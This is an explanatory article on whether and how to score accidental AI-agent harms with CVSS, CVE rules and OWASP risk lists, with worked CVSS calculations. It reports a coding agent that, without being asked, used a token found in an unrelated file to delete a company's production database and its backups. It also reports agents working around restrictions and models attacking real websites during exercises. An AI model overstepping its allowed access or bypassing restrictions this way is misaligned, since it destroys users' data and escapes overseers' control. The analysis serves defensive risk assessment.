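# Scoring accidental AI agent harms with CVSS, OWASP risk ratings and AI-specific variants

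## Vulnerability scores and harms without an attacker

Vulnerability scoring systems rate how serious a software flaw is, so that people can decide which flaws to fix first. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, from a non-profit that works on application security, is a looser scheme that teams can adapt to their own products. Both assume an attacker who finds a weakness in a product and uses it to steal, alter or block something.

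AI agents can cause harm without an attacker. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or a cloud provider's programming interface (API). An attacker can turn an agent against its owner, for instance by planting hostile text in a web page that the agent reads. But agents also delete databases, overwrite files and send unwanted messages while following a benign instruction, which here means a request from a legitimate user who wants no harm, with no hostile text in anything the agent reads. The resulting damage is an accidental agent harm. A security team that has to rank such a harm alongside software flaws will want to score it, but the scoring systems begin with questions about an attacker.

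### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which those firms depended on. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

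The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system where mistakes should do no harm. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Deleting a volume requires an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains, and he did not know that it also authorised everything else in his account.

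The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, a volume's ID and the command *volumeDelete*. Railway's API did not require confirmation. The volume held production data, and according to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its standing rules forbade destructive commands in git, the version-control tool, unless the user requested them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, but few people would read the rule as permitting it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that word suggests, because it is a text a language model wrote on request after the event, not a log of what led to the command. The incident does establish the sequence of actions, which Railway's own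 account matches.

The two companies disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all and that each one was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project. He conceded that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the job needed. He also confirmed that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the same deletion through the API took effect at once.

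The backups seem to have been deleted too. Railway kept a customer's scheduled backups with the volume they copied, and its documentation page *Backups* includes the caveat that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane was therefore left with a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

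Accounts of the recovery differ, mainly because the most widely read one was written before it happened. Crane posted about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover anything, and he described a business running on the old copy with large gaps in its data. That was accurate on the Saturday but out of date by the end of the weekend. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a follow-up post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes from when the two made contact. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. The three-month loss was therefore temporary, though PocketOS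 went without its live data for roughly two days, of which Railway's repair took only 30 minutes.

Railway could do this because it keeps a second set of copies, which it calls "disaster backups", at another site in case of fires and hardware failures. Abdelwahab added that the old API route had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the interface. His account doesn't make clear which set Railway restored from. Another customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told that customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. An outsider trying to judge in April whether this command caused permanent loss would have found conflicting answers from Railway's staff, one in the support forum and another two weeks later on the company blog.

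Railway has since changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, and it delays the deletion of backups as well. This looks very much like a vendor patching a flaw, but whose flaw it was is harder to settle. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cooper, in his statement to ABC News, blamed a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions, along with an old endpoint that lacked the delay. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), a commentary from a security advisory firm, attributes the failure to human design choices, including excessive access and a shared blast radius (how much an action damages beyond its intended target). Each diagnosis points to a different product or setting, and a vulnerability score has to attach to one of them.

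### How often this happens

Incidents like the one at PocketOS have happened elsewhere, but nobody has a good count of them. The most usable count comes from Cyera, a data-security vendor. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published on 28 May, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started from 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026. They cleaned and grouped the reports with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed the results by hand and kept 344 that concerned businesses. They found that in 188 of those, an AI system did harm in production with no attacker involved. They class 137 incidents as real-world damage, and 65 of those as deletion or code destruction. In almost all of the 65, a coding agent had access to a shell or a code repository and ran destructive commands without a confirmation step.

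These figures need some care. The chart on the same page shows 69 deletions, while the text gives 65. The three main categories of incident add up to 218, which is more than 188, so either some incidents are counted twice or the categories include cases outside the 188. The examples also vary in relevance. One is a customer-service chatbot whose records sat in a publicly accessible database, which sounds more like ordinary misconfiguration than an agent's action. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the problem.

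The larger limitation is that no one knows how many agent runs in the same period ended without damage. Halamish and Tokarev also counted only events that were public and dramatic enough for someone to report, and they acknowledge that quiet failures are probably missing. The count is decent evidence that agents have repeatedly destroyed data at many organisations without an attacker's help, but a company cannot use it to estimate how likely its own agent is to do so.

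### Who scores a vulnerability

The usual process for tracking and scoring vulnerabilities starts with CVE, the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier such as CVE-2026-58484. A vulnerability is, roughly, a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software vendors, issue the identifiers and often supply a severity score with the entry.

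Until recently, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave almost every CVE entry a second score in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes the entries with added detail. NIST could not keep up with submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Its staff processed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, but a backlog remained. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has added detail only to entries that meet its priority criteria. It also no longer routinely adds a second score where the numbering authority has supplied one, so the authority's score is now the only public one for many vulnerabilities.

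The scores follow CVSS, which belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit whose members are mostly incident-response teams. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use. In both, an analyst answers a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, called metrics, and the answers determine the score. The analyst also publishes the answers as a short string, called the vector, so that others can see how the answers produced the score.

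Version 4.0 sorts its metrics into four groups. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) describes them as follows:

- Base metrics cover the qualities of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and from one organisation to the next. The maintainer of the product usually sets them, or a third party on its behalf.
- Threat metrics cover what attackers are currently doing, such as whether working exploit code is in circulation.
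- Environmental metrics let an affected organisation fit the score to its own systems, for example by recording how important the machine is or what protections surround it.
- Supplemental metrics add context and never change the score.

Version 3.1 has no supplemental group and calls the metrics that change over time "temporal". Organisations that use the software are responsible for the threat and environmental metrics, and public databases typically publish the base score alone. FIRST wants people to label that score CVSS-B to distinguish it from scores that include the other groups. If nobody fills in those groups, version 4.0 uses defaults that assume the highest severity.

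Both versions divide the scale into the same bands. A score of 0.0 is None, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical.

### Severity and risk

NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", although people often read a base score as a measure of danger. Risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is. A base score assumes that the attacker already knows about the vulnerability, and it takes the reasonable worst case across all the environments where the product might run. It doesn't estimate how often anyone will attempt an attack or what a particular company could lose.

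A flaw with a CVSS base score of 7.1 has the same score on a student's spare laptop as on the server that holds a hospital's appointments. The difference has to come from the environmental metrics or from outside CVSS. FIRST lists some of the factors outside CVSS: regulatory requirements, the number of customers affected, financial losses, threats to life or property, and damage to reputation. Most of the harm in the PocketOS case is on that list. The harm that mattered to Crane was to the rental firms with customers at the counter, and even a correctly assigned base score would not reflect it.

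This matters more for accidents than for attacks. A team can sort ordinary vulnerabilities by severity first, then check whether attackers are exploiting them. Accidents have no attackers to watch, so the second step needs different evidence.

### The CVSS 3.1 base formula

CVSS 3.1 turns the base metrics into a number by means of a short formula. Three of its inputs are the impact metrics, which record the loss of confidentiality (keeping information from people without authorisation), integrity (keeping it trustworthy) and availability (keeping it within reach). Four more are the exploitability metrics, which describe how easily an attacker can use the flaw. The eighth metric, Scope, records whether damage crosses from the flawed component to something under another security authority. When Scope is Unchanged, meaning that the damage does not cross, the calculation runs:

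ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

ISS stands for impact sub-score. If the impact is zero, the whole score is zero. A changed Scope brings in a different impact formula and slightly different constants. FIRST assigns these values for the unchanged case:

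| Metric | What the analyst decides | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
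| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

In the ISS line, each additional loss adds less to the result. One High impact produces 0.56, two produce 0.81, and three produce 0.91, so total loss on all three counts rates only about 1.6 times as high as total loss on one. The exploitability line multiplies its factors, so one difficult condition lowers the whole product. At their highest values, the impact term is 5.87 and the exploitability term is 3.89. Factors about the attacker can therefore account for about two-fifths of 9.8, the highest possible score when Scope is unchanged.

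Constants in the CVSS formula such as 6.42 and 8.22 come from fitting it to expert judgement, not from physical measurement. FIRST's working group took real vulnerabilities and assigned each a set of metric values and a severity level. It then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to tune the formula until its output roughly matched those judgements, accepting errors of up to half a point. The formula thus summarises expert opinion about flaws that attackers can exploit, and nothing in the description of that work suggests that anyone tuned it on accidents.

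FIRST describes the formula as an approximation to a lookup table. Version 4.0 scores come directly from a lookup table, so the arithmetic above applies only to version 3.1.

### A deletion that has a score

CVE-2026-58484, for example, is a flaw in Network-AI, an open-source tool for coordinating several AI agents, that let an attacker delete files. The tool keeps backups, each with a small file called a manifest that records where the backup is stored. When the tool cleaned up old backups, it deleted everything at the location given in the manifest, including subfolders, without checking that the location was a backup. An attacker who could edit a manifest could therefore enter any folder that the tool's user account had access to, and the next clean-up would erase it. Version 5.12.2 fixed this by recalculating the location and refusing to delete anything outside the backup folder.

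OSV's *CVE-2026-58484* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry whose number GitHub assigned, gives a value for each of the eight CVSS base metrics. The attacker needs local access to the machine (AV:L) and an ordinary user's privileges (PR:L). The attack works reliably (AC:L) and needs no help from anyone else (UI:N). Scope is unchanged (S:U). The attacker learns nothing confidential (C:N) but can destroy data completely, so the losses of integrity (I:H) and availability (A:H) are both rated High.

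With the constants in place of the letters, the impact side is:

ISS = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 1 − 0.1936 = 0.8064

Impact = 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.18

The exploitability side is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83

The unrounded sum is 7.012. CVSS always rounds up, so the base score is 7.1, in the High band. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58484* (2026), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has no version 4.0 score for comparison. The institute marked that field as pending analysis in July.

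GitHub's choice of None for User Interaction is debatable. The deletion happens only when something runs the clean-up, and FIRST tells analysts to choose Required when a separate user, or a process that a user started, has to take part. GitHub may have chosen None because a local attacker could start the clean-up personally or wait for an automatic one. Choosing Required would lower exploitability to 1.34 and the score to 6.6, which is Medium, even though the same files would be lost.

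If the impact stays the same, the score for the erased folder can still range from 5.3 to 9.1, depending only on the answers about how an attacker gets in. The score would be 9.1, or Critical, if anyone on the internet could trigger the deletion without an account. It would be 5.3 if triggering the deletion took physical access, administrator rights, unusual conditions and another person's cooperation.

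### The same folder, with nobody attacking

Now suppose no one has altered the manifest. A developer asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent mistakes a folder for an old backup and erases it. The same files are missing from the same machine. The impact term seems like it should still be 5.18, because the ISS line doesn't depend on why the data disappeared.

The other 1.83 points are a problem because they depend on describing an attacker. A valid CVSS vector needs all eight base metrics, so the analyst must choose an Attack Vector, and every option describes where an attacker is. The exploitability term cannot go below 0.12, and reaching that minimum means describing an attacker with physical access and administrator rights, even though there was no attacker. The analyst could assign the role of attacker to the agent, the developer, or an imaginary outsider who might have caused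 the same deletion on purpose. Each choice gives a different number, and nothing in the accident favours one over another.

PocketOS is harder to score. Network-AI had a clear defect, a missing check, which a later version fixed. In the PocketOS case, the token was valid and Railway's API carried out the command as documented. An analyst would have to decide whether there was a vulnerability to score before asking how the score changes without an attacker.

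## Whether an accidental harm counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August, is the usual authority on what counts as a vulnerability. The first half of its definition requires a weakness that "can be exploited" to do harm. The second half describes conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a security policy, written or unwritten.

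The wording in the first half is "can be exploited", so a numbering authority needs reason to think that an attack is possible, but doesn't need an actual attack. An accident can therefore expose an ordinary vulnerability, even though nobody exploits anything when an agent follows a benign instruction. The PocketOS agent came across a token that could destroy a production database, and a thief who copied the file containing it could have done the same damage.

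A weakness that does damage only by accident is harder to classify. Suppose a model occasionally misreads a folder name and deletes the wrong folder, and no outsider can cause this. The first half of the definition isn't met. The second half may be, because it doesn't mention an exploiter, and an agent that deletes files outside its task has arguably violated an implicit policy. The rules don't make clear whether meeting one half is enough. Their examples of a security impact include "a decrease in availability of a target", which describes a deleted folder. But a literal reading is too broad, because a word processor that corrupts a file on saving also makes data less available, and few people would call that a security flaw.

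Several of the other rules favour a person who wants an identifier for an agent's mistake:

- A numbering authority may not refuse solely because the product is AI, or because it runs in the cloud.
- It should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.
- If it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning one, so that people have a way to refer to the problem.
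- It may decide that changes in the world have turned an old design into a new vulnerability. The examples include encryption methods that faster computers made insecure.

### Four possible flaws at PocketOS

The rules call for a separate identifier for each flaw that can be fixed independently. Conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination share one identifier. The PocketOS deletion had at least four candidates for an identifier: the token, the API, the coding tool and the model. Each could be fixed separately and could cause trouble without the other three.

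The over-broad token has the best claim to being a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's rules, a default setting that leads to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour should count as one, and the reach of the PocketOS token surprised Crane. He and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered a narrower token. The fault lies in the default if it did and in the design if it didn't, so the token could count as a vulnerability either way. An attacker who stole such a token could also exploit its broad access.

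The API's immediate deletion is more debatable as a vulnerability. Immediate deletion is normal behaviour for an API, and Railway had documented the loss of backups. But anyone with a stolen token could use the API to skip the dashboard's grace period. The rule about a changing world may also help. Immediate deletion was tolerable when the caller was usually a script that a person had written and checked, but it is less so when the caller is an agent that guesses.

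Cursor sent the request without asking anyone, and whether that counts as a vulnerability depends largely on who chose that behaviour. A product that runs destructive commands unprompted by default could have an insecure default. If an authorised user has switched the prompts off, and the documentation explains what that does, the rules advise against calling it a vulnerability. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes an earlier case with the same uncertainty. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, recovery software could not salvage most of the developer's lost media files. One commenter could reproduce the deletion only in "Turbo mode", in which the agent runs terminal commands without approval. If the developer had turned that mode on, his loss would be the same, but the case for an identifier would be much weaker.

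The model's unchecked guess about staging has the weakest claim of the four to being a vulnerability. The model is a product, and a numbering authority would have no grounds to refuse it just because it is AI. But the authority would have to describe the flaw well enough to distinguish it from similar ones, and "sometimes guesses wrongly about what a command will do" describes every language model. If an attacker could reliably cause the bad guess with planted text, the authority would have something specific to record, but it would be a different flaw from the one that hurt PocketOS.

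A fifth contributor was PocketOS's own setup, which left the token in a file the agent could read. The rules discourage identifiers for products that were never publicly available, and a public alert about one company's file would help nobody else.

The procedure for assigning an identifier also affects the outcome. The numbering authority whose remit fits best, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign one. If it refuses or stays silent for 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide. Each supplier with such an authority would therefore rule first on its own part in the deletion, and Railway's chief executive had already blamed the customer's AI.

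### The case for treating accidents as security flaws

OWASP has taken the broadest view. Its list of the ten main risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs) includes *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which classes excessive agency as a vulnerability that permits damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Common triggers include prompt injection, in which an attacker gets the model to read hostile text, and hallucination caused by "poorly-engineered benign prompts, or just a poorly-performing model".

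According to OWASP, the root cause is that a developer has given the agent more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. One example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. PocketOS fits this description because the token gave the agent excessive permissions and the lack of a confirmation step gave it excessive autonomy.

The practical argument for counting accidental harms as vulnerabilities is that the fix is the same. A token that can reach production is dangerous whether someone fools the model or the model makes a mistake, and narrowing the token's access addresses both. If a company sends attacks to its security team and accidents to its reliability team, two teams end up handling the same defect. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which adds an uplift for AI agents to a CVSS score, also allows for accidents. In one of its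 examples, an agent misreads "clear cache" as an order to delete the root directory, the folder that contains all the others.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its ten-risk list on 3 August, moving excessive agency from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the 2026 definition as damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs", which repeats the 2025 wording. Only manipulated outputs require an attacker. The phrase about benign prompts comes from the 2025 text, so readers of the newer definition must infer from "unexpected" and "ambiguous" that it covers accidents, which is easy to do.

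Excessive agency's rise in rank is decent evidence that practitioners worry more about agents with too much power, but it can't show that accidents in particular have become more common, because the entry pools them with attacks. For the first time, OWASP based the ranking on incident records as well as a vote among practitioners. According to ReversingLabs, a security vendor, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The records count for a quarter of the ranking and the vote for three-quarters. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary from another vendor, describes excessive agency as the risk on which the vote and the records agree most clearly, though it also describes the disclosure of sensitive information that way.

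OWASP also uses "vulnerability" more loosely than the CVE Program does. It applies the term to excessive agency, which is a kind of bad design, whereas a CVE identifier belongs to one instance of a weakness in a named product. But CVE records classify weaknesses using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of flaw types, and MITRE, which maintains it, lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term for CWE-250, the weakness of operating with more privilege than necessary. A numbering authority that wanted to write up Railway's token could therefore classify it under CWE-250.

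However, concrete entries about excessive agency tend to assume an attacker. *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency (LLM08)*, a note from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, concerns voice agents with too many permissions and describes the harm as attackers using them for phishing and misinformation. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, written for Android developers, also explains the danger through an attacker who tricks the model. *Excessive LLM agency*, from the catalogue of the security firm Fluid Attacks, includes a default CVSS 3.1 vector. The entry names the threat as an "Authenticated attacker from the Internet" but sets Attack Vector to Local, which is hard to reconcile.

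### The case against

One objection to counting accidental harms as vulnerabilities is that they can't be fully patched. A typical vulnerability is fixed in a particular version of the software. Network-AI's clean-up flaw, for instance, existed until version 5.12.2. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a copy from March 2025, covers a related problem, the malicious misuse of product features. It distinguishes a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent to a feature that needs protection around it. An agent's ability to delete files is a feature in this sense. A developer who asks an agent to free disk space wants it to delete things, and no patch can block every wrong deletion while allowing every right one.

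Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, makes a related argument in the ReversingLabs article. A reviewer can inspect ordinary software before release because its behaviour is fixed, but an agent generates its behaviour each time it runs. He expects agent security to look more like site reliability engineering, which keeps large services running by detecting failures and recovering quickly. He also doubts that excessive agency deserves its high rank, because an agent needs some freedom to find and fix its own faults.

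The lack of a patch is weak evidence that an accidental harm isn't a vulnerability. The CVE rules don't require a patch, and hardly anyone denies that prompt injection is a security problem, though it has no complete fix either. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out in the same article that every defence against prompt injection lowers its probability "without reaching zero".

The governance objection is harder to answer, because a CVE record has to name an affected product. Much of what went wrong at PocketOS came from choices about who and what could reach production, as IANS argued, and some of those choices were the customer's. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) explains a similar distinction in European law. Since 11 September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report an actively exploited vulnerability, but the Act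 governs products and doesn't cover how a customer deploys an agent. An accident like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside the reporting duty, both because nobody was exploiting anything and because part of the fault lay in the deployment.

Both sides have a point because they are looking at different parts of the same incident. Railway could narrow the token's scope and delay deletions, and it did add the delay, so the broad token and the immediate deletion resemble vulnerabilities. The model's tendency to guess is more like a failure rate, which Anthropic can reduce but can't patch away, so a single verdict on the whole incident would misclassify one part of it.

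### How vendors treat reports without an attacker

Vendors have to decide whether an accidental harm counts as a vulnerability whenever a researcher reports an agent's mistake for a reward. In Microsoft's severity table for flaws in AI systems, the ratings for prompt injection depend on what an attacker could do. A flaw is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, without the user clicking anything. If the attack needs a click, the rating drops to Important. The table doesn't cover an agent that deletes its own user's database by mistake.

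Microsoft has a separate category for problems that arise from malfunction as well as misuse, but it covers harmful content such as hate speech and has no severity ratings. Microsoft can classify anything unlisted at its discretion. It could therefore accept a report of an accidental deletion, but the researcher could not predict the rating. Payment can depend on that rating. In December 2024, the bounty rules for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, required a severity of Critical or Important on this scale.

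Google separates attacks from misbehaviour more sharply. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the rules at the programme's launch in October 2025. Attacks that modify a victim's account or data were in scope and carried the highest reward, $20,000 in flagship products. Alignment issues, where a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions, were out of scope. So were hallucinations, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google asked people to report content problems through the feedback tools in each product because it didn't think a vulnerability programme was the right format. A researcher who showed that an attacker could make an agent erase a customer's data would therefore have had a strong claim to a reward, while a report of an agent erasing the same data by mistake would most likely have gone to the feedback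 tools.

OpenAI's (2026) Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March, leaves the most room for reports of accidental harm. It covers problems that pose a real risk "even if they don’t meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". One category is for agentic products that perform "some potentially harmful action" the other categories don't list, provided that the report shows plausible and material harm. The wording doesn't require an attacker, so a report of a PocketOS-style deletion by an OpenAI agent could qualify.

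The details suggest that the programme is still designed mainly around attacks. OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, but sets no comparable threshold for other harmful actions. A serious accident might occur in only one of several hundred runs, which makes it hard for a researcher to demonstrate and for OpenAI to check. For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI also looks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so it again expects something that can be patched. OpenAI accepts these reports as safety issues, in a programme separate from its security bounty, and is willing to pay for an accident without calling it a vulnerability.

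Bounty platforms have noticed the mismatch too. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* recommends that companies rate some AI problems on their own severity scale, based on the worst outcome for the customer.

### When the agent works around a restriction

In the simplest accidents, the agent has the access it needs and uses it badly. Sometimes an agent meets a restriction and works around it to finish its task. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

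Whether such an agent is an attacker depends partly on whether an attacker has to intend harm. Anthropic examined similar questions after more serious incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python code. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

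Anthropic called these actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, didn't coordinate with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That view is reasonable but limited, and it also means that these were not accidents that happened while the models were following benign instructions. Less reassuringly, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It did so even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

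If Claude got in through a flaw in the company website it attacked, the flaw would get the same CVSS score as if a criminal had found it, because no CVSS metric records motive.

For scoring, it is more useful to ask whether the agent got past a control that should have stopped it. If it did, the control has a weakness that someone else could exploit, and the scorer can treat the agent as the attacker. If the agent only used access it already had, the harm is an accident, and there may be nothing to exploit. An investigator can often determine this from logs, which are much less help with motive. The test doesn't replace Anthropic's kind of assessment, since a model that regularly defeats controls is worrying even if each control is patched.

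PocketOS is a borderline case. When a credential mismatch blocked the agent, it used a different credential that nobody had given it for the job, as an intruder might. But an intruder would first have had to break in to read the file containing that token, whereas the agent could already open it, and Railway's API accepted the token because it carried the necessary authority. No control failed, so by this test the deletion was an accident. An analyst could still score the over-broad token as a vulnerability, but the vector would describe a thief's route to the database rather than the agent's.

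## CVSS exploitability metrics when nobody is attacking

To score an accident with CVSS, an analyst has to fill in the exploitability metrics, even though they describe an attacker. Version 4.0 keeps the four from version 3.1 and adds a fifth, Attack Requirements. It also has a threat metric, Exploit Maturity.

### What the metrics assume

Attack Vector raises the score the further away an attacker can be. FIRST's reasoning is that more people could attack a machine over a network than could get close enough to touch it. An accident has no attackers, so this reasoning doesn't apply. A scorer could still choose a value based on the location of the product at fault. For PocketOS, Cursor is an editor on a developer's machine, which suggests Local, while Railway's API accepts requests over the internet, which suggests Network. But distance had no effect on the damage, because the same command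 would have destroyed the same volume from anywhere.

Attack Complexity means different things in CVSS 3.1 and 4.0. In 3.1 it covers conditions beyond the attacker's control, and Low means an attacker can expect to succeed every time, so a scorer would probably choose High for a mistake an agent makes only occasionally. In 4.0 it covers only the security mechanisms an attacker must get around, and FIRST excludes the number of attempts. Nothing blocked the PocketOS agent's request, so the 4.0 value would be Low. The token does not change this value. Although 4.0 counts obtaining a secret as High, anything to do with authentication belongs under Privileges Required.

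The analyst must also decide which settings to assume. According to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), the analyst should assume whatever configuration the attack needs, as long as it is reasonable, and switching off security features is not. This rule works poorly for a coding agent set to run commands without approval. If that setting counts as reasonable, the base score assumes that everyone uses it; otherwise, the base score doesn't cover the accident. Either way, the score can't distinguish a cautious customer from a careless one, although the setting probably has a large effect on how often accidents happen.

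Privileges Required lowers the score when an attacker needs more access beforehand, because few attackers start out as administrators. That reasoning doesn't hold for an agent, which starts with whatever access its user gave it or left exposed. More access also means that an agent's mistake can destroy more. The PocketOS token had authority over the whole account, which fits the definition of High. But a rating of High would lower the deletion's score because of the same access that made the deletion possible. An analyst could also argue for None, which FIRST recommends for most flaws involving hard-coded credentials. A token in a readable file is somewhat similar, though here the customer had left it there, not the vendor.

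The value for User Interaction depends on who counts as the attacker. If the user is the attacker, the value is None because nobody else took part. If the agent is the attacker, the user's request looks like interaction, so the value in CVSS 3.1 is Required. Version 4.0 replaces Required with Passive and Active. Active means the user consciously interacts with the vulnerable system and "the attacker's payload", but a benign instruction involves no payload.

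One of FIRST's examples of Active user interaction, a user accepting a security prompt, does fit some accidents. A deletion that needs a person's approval is less likely than one that doesn't, so User Interaction comes closest of these metrics to measuring something useful about accidents. But it makes little sense to lower the score because a user made an ordinary request, since people use agents by making requests and a request is no obstacle to an accident.

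### Three scores for one deletion

Suppose three analysts score the PocketOS deletion in version 3.1. They agree on a total loss of integrity and availability, no loss of confidentiality and an unchanged Scope. The impact term is therefore 5.18, as it was for the Network-AI flaw. They disagree only about who the attacker was:

- The user reading treats the developer as the attacker, working on their own machine with administrator rights and no help from anyone.
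- The agent reading treats the agent as the attacker, with an ordinary user's privileges, and counts the developer's request as interaction.
- The network reading treats the agent as a program somewhere on the internet that faces no barrier at all, since it already has a working token.

The base formula gives each reading a different exploitability term, which the analyst adds to 5.18 and rounds up:

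| Reading | Vector | Exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | AV:L/AC:L/PR:H/UI:N | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.80 | 6.0 (Medium) |
| Agent | AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:R | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 1.34 | 6.6 (Medium) |
| Network | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 | 9.1 (Critical) |

The same lost data therefore scores anywhere from Medium to Critical. The most doubtful value in the network reading is None for Privileges Required, because Railway's API did require a token. Changing that value to Low reduces the score from Critical to 8.1 (High), and changing it to High reduces the score to 6.5 (Medium).

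The 3.1-point gap between the user and network readings comes from the inputs rather than the formula. NIST (2022) compared CVSS base scores with the expert opinions behind them and found an average distance of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40, so the gap is nearly eight times the maximum. The formula converts facts about an attacker into a score quite faithfully, but those facts don't exist here because there is no attacker.

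### Why a house rule doesn't fix the ranking

A company could end the disagreement with a rule, such as always treating the agent as the attacker. But its analysts would then give nearly every accident in a product the same exploitability values, because the agent runs on the same machines with the same privileges and always starts from a user's request. With the agent as the attacker, deleting a temporary folder and deleting the production database both get 1.34 points for exploitability. Adding the same number to every score leaves the order unchanged, so only the impact metrics affect the ranking.

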